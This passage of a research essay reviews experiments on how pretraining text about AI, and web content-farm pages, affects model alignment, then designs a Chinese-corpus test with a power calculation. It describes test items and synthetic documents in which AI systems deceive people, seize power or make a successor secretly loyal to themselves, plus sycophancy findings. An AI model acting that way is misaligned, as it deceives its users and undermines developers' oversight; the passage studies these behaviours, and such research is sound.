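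The 301 versions of the Luoyang page contain about 180,000 characters of repeated advice. One such site is far too small to use up a noticeable part of a large model's capacity. The experiments that found wasted capacity used training text that was at least 10% junk, so the concern is a language in which many such sites together make up a substantial part of the corpus. Even then, the amount of wasted capacity would depend on how often each page recurs and how many unique details it contains.

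Labelling each page with its site's address might help the model store less of this material. Many corpora keep the address beside the text, but a model can use it only if the developer includes it in training. Otherwise, the model has to recognise the site by its style, which is easy for a page of casino slogans and much harder for fluent advice. In the biography experiment, useful and junk biographies used the same sentence templates, so without a label the model had little to distinguish them by.

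None of these experiments trained a model on template pages and measured its stances. The brain-rot study comes closest because it measured personality, but its clearest result is about reasoning, and it trained models on short, viral English posts. A test of template pages would need several model families, repeated runs, and a control trained on ordinary pages in the same language. It would also need to measure the models' behavior in realistic tasks, because Llama's questionnaire scores changed greatly even after training on the control posts.

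## An experiment that changed what pretraining text says about AI

In the brain-rot study and the experiment with scripted Chinese news, researchers further trained existing models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained models from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. They tested whether training a model on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people or seizing power makes it more likely to choose such actions itself.

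### Four versions of one model

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered English web corpus. It was then trained on another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, the last stage of pretraining, which uses longer and better documents.

The baseline model was trained on this text unchanged. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed pages about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeats of other pages replaced them. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% more (5.5 billion tokens) of documents written by other language models. In one set of documents, AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations, and in the other they behave badly.

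The test has 4,174 questions, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question offers one acceptable action and one "misaligned" action, which goes against what the AI's developers or users want. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

The added documents closely match part of this test. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the group generated about 2,800 documents of each kind. These documents put an AI in a situation similar to the one in the question, in forms such as news reports, lectures and film summaries. The group generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, so the results on those questions show whether an effect spreads to new situations.

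All four models then had the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices:

| Training text | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Pages about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
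| Badly behaved AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. They lowered the score on article questions by 35.5 points before post-training and by 21.7 points after it, and they worked about as well on the textbook questions.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the score by six points on the matching questions and hardly at all on the others. After post-training, the model trained on these documents scored better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training, as in the experiment with 4chan posts.

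Removing pages about AI lowered the score on article questions by 14 points, but only 4 points of that drop remained after post-training. The blocklist included technical terms such as "RLHF" as well as the names of fictional villains such as HAL 9000, so it is unclear whether the drop came from removing the bad examples or from removing discussion of AI in general.

Each row comes from a single training run. The group's standard errors, at most two points, cover only changes in the wording and order of the options. Another run on the same text might give a somewhat different score, so a six-point rise is much less certain than a 35-point drop.

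### Timing, capability and later training

The group also tried adding the documents at the very end, in an extra stage of one billion tokens. When half of those tokens were about well-behaved AI, the misaligned share on article questions fell to 0.9% before post-training and 15.2% after it. The same amount of text about badly behaved AI raised the share to 73.5% before post-training and left it at 45.7% afterward, compared with 34.9% for the baseline. Examples of badly behaved AI therefore made the final model worse when they came last, although they had made it better when spread throughout training. Most studies of junk text add it last, so they may overstate the effect of junk scattered through a real corpus.

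Adding the good documents throughout training lowered the average on seven capability tests from 49% to 45%. Adding them late lowered it by only two points. Adding the bad documents throughout also lowered it, to 46%, so the loss probably comes from the extra synthetic text or the changed order of the data rather than from good behaviour.

Another 728 million tokens of training on programming and multiple-choice questions left the differences between the models largely intact. But training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice made all four models broadly misaligned, including the one previously trained on text about well-behaved AI.

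### Follow-ups in 2026

Before the experiment, AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argued that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment. One reason it gave was that Claude 4 mostly behaved like the helpful assistant it was post-trained to be, not like the Terminator. The 22 points that remained after post-training are evidence against the strongest version of this view, but Tice and colleagues' post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that companies use to teach reasoning.

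In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested that stage by training models the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, followed by reasoning training but no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models scored in the expected order, though closer together. On most chat tests, the good and bad documents gave similar results, and both did at least as well as no documents. On agent tests, the average differences were not significant. The effect therefore seems to weaken as the tests become less like the situations in the documents.

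Post-training can also override such text with very few examples. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for doing this fairly. After 8,192 practice examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, the model followed the charter in 90% of cases where the fair crew was not the cheapest. When 164 of those examples favoured the cheaper crew over the fair one, the figure dropped to 13%. In conversation, the two versions of the model still endorsed the charter about equally often, so a test that only asked for the model's opinions would have missed the change.

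In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that text had stronger effects when it appeared early in training. They inserted short first-person moral reflections into about 10% of pretraining documents, which increased the number of tokens by only 0.55%. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on the reflections throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas. Models trained on the same reflections only at the end ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained without the reflections.

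The early reflections' advantage in avoiding risky choices was about 4 points in a smaller model with less training and 19 points in the larger one. It also depended on post-training conversations that matched the reflections. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that late text works nearly as well. The results may differ because reflections spread over millions of ordinary pages teach something different from articles about AI.

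### Stories about AI and pages about washing machines

These experiments show that a small share of pretraining text can change a model's choices, even after some kinds of post-training. Most research on content farms lacks evidence of this link. But the documents were written for the experiments, and they describe how an AI acts, which is also what the models were tested on. The scripted news was also on the subject of the test questions. By contrast, the Luoyang repair page does not mention AI, and neither do most casino adverts or compositions on perseverance.

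The experiment includes evidence that relevance matters. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction about good AI systems, including versions of *Huckleberry Finn* and other old novels with a loyal AI companion, but these stories were far less effective than the matched documents. If stories about a friendly AI hardly change what a model does in a dilemma about shutdown, a page on drain pumps is unlikely to change it at all. The experiment's texts also had little effect on broad personality traits such as agreeableness.

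Content farms could still matter in two ways. First, some of their pages discuss AI, for example in lists of tools for writing school essays, and these pages might make up much of the text about AI in a small language. Nobody appears to have measured how content farms portray AI in any language other than English. Second, farm text could affect how models treat the other subjects it covers, such as health, shopping and how to please a superior. Testing models with questions about deception and power would not reveal that effect.

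### Whether a shift would cross languages

Tice and colleagues used only English, and no published study appears to have repeated their experiment in another language. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) provides related evidence that adding a second language to pretraining affects how a model represents concepts in the first. The researchers trained 40 small models on English alone or on English plus one of eight other languages, including Chinese, and measured where 1,000 English concepts lay inside each model along contrasts such as "individual" and "collective". The bilingual models differed from the English-only models more than English-only models with different random starting points differed from each other, even when the bilingual and English-only models had seen the same amount of English. These internal differences do not necessarily change a model's answers.

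Changes from later training partly carry over to other languages. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a Qwen model on English examples to flatter users less also lowered its sycophancy rate on Chinese prompts, from 97.5% to 75.2%. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), models that had first learned compassion from added documents kept more of it after training on English programming exercises than after training on general English instructions. The gap was 32 points on English questions and 26 on questions in other languages.

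The effect of Chinese farm text would have to carry over the other way, from Chinese to other languages. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) offers some support, since internal directions found with Chinese text also steered a model's values in five other languages. However, steering acts on a finished model, and training on the scripted Chinese news shifted English answers less than Chinese ones.

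### A direct test with Chinese template sites

Researchers could run a direct test by pretraining ten models, five on a Chinese corpus that includes template sites and five on the same corpus without them. Each model might have 3 billion parameters and train on 200 billion tokens, 80% Chinese and 20% English. In the first corpus, template pages would make up 10% of the Chinese tokens, slightly more than the 2–8% of Chinese pages that human readers of HPLT 3.0 judged unnatural.

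In the second corpus, an equal number of tokens from ordinary Chinese pages on the same subjects would replace them. For example, a forum thread about a broken washing machine might replace the Luoyang page. If the subjects weren't matched, the models would differ in the topics they were trained on as well as in how people had produced the text. The replacements should also be new pages, because repeating existing ones, as Tice and colleagues did, adds a second difference. FineWeb2's Chinese text, taken after deduplication but before the quality rules are applied, would be a good source because its template pages are ones that a common deduplication method misses.

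Researchers would then give all ten models the same post-training, half of it in Chinese, and test them before and after it. The test could have 2,000 prompts in Chinese, each with an English translation. Translation is probably a minor source of error, since *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that it had a tiny effect on English and Chinese moral tests compared with the effect of the language itself.

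The prompts should test behaviour that template pages might influence, such as whether the model recommends a paid repair when the user could clean the filter at home, or whether it approves a business plan with an obvious flaw. Some prompts should give the model a task, because the charter experiment showed that a model's choices can change while its stated opinions stay the same. A judge that doesn't know which corpus a model was trained on would mark each answer yes or no.

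Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000. Computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so a model in this test would need (3/6.9) × (200/550), or about 16%, as much computation as theirs. That is about $5,500 per model and $55,000 for all ten, excluding the cost of finding and checking the template pages.

### The smallest effect it could find

Two kinds of chance would blur the result. A different set of prompts would give a different score, and so would another training run on the same corpus. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is roughly

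SE = √(d/n + 2σ²/k)

Here n is the number of prompts, d is the share of prompts on which two models from different corpora get different marks, k is the number of models per corpus, and σ is the standard deviation of scores between runs on the same corpus. Suppose that d is 20% and σ is 2 percentage points. With 2,000 prompts and five models per corpus,

SE = √(0.20/2,000 + 2 × 0.02²/5) = √0.00026 = 0.016

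or 1.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 3.2 standard errors with ten models, or 5.2 points. It would be enough, for example, if 30% of answers recommended the paid repair in one group and just over 35% in the other. Other designs give these results:

| Models per corpus | Prompts | Smallest detectable difference |
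|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 7.6 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 5.2 points |
| 5 | 20,000 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 4.0 points |

Doubling the number of models helps slightly more than writing ten times as many prompts. A single pair of models would seem more sensitive, with a detection limit of 2.8 points, only if one ignored variation between runs, which typically makes two models from the same corpus differ by about that much.

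The calculation depends on σ, which is a guess. If scores varied by 5 points between runs, the limit for five models per corpus and 2,000 prompts would rise to 10.6 points. Researchers could train two or three models on one corpus first to get a rough estimate of σ, then decide how many they need.

A limit of 5.2 points is about a quarter of the 21.7-point effect that on-topic documents still had after post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Template pages could easily have an effect smaller than 5.2 points. Even so, a measured difference of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7 points either way, which would rule out a large effect on the behaviour tested. Showing that an effect is stronger in Chinese than in English is harder because it means comparing two uncertain differences. If their errors were independent, the gap between the languages would have to be about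 7 points to be detectable.
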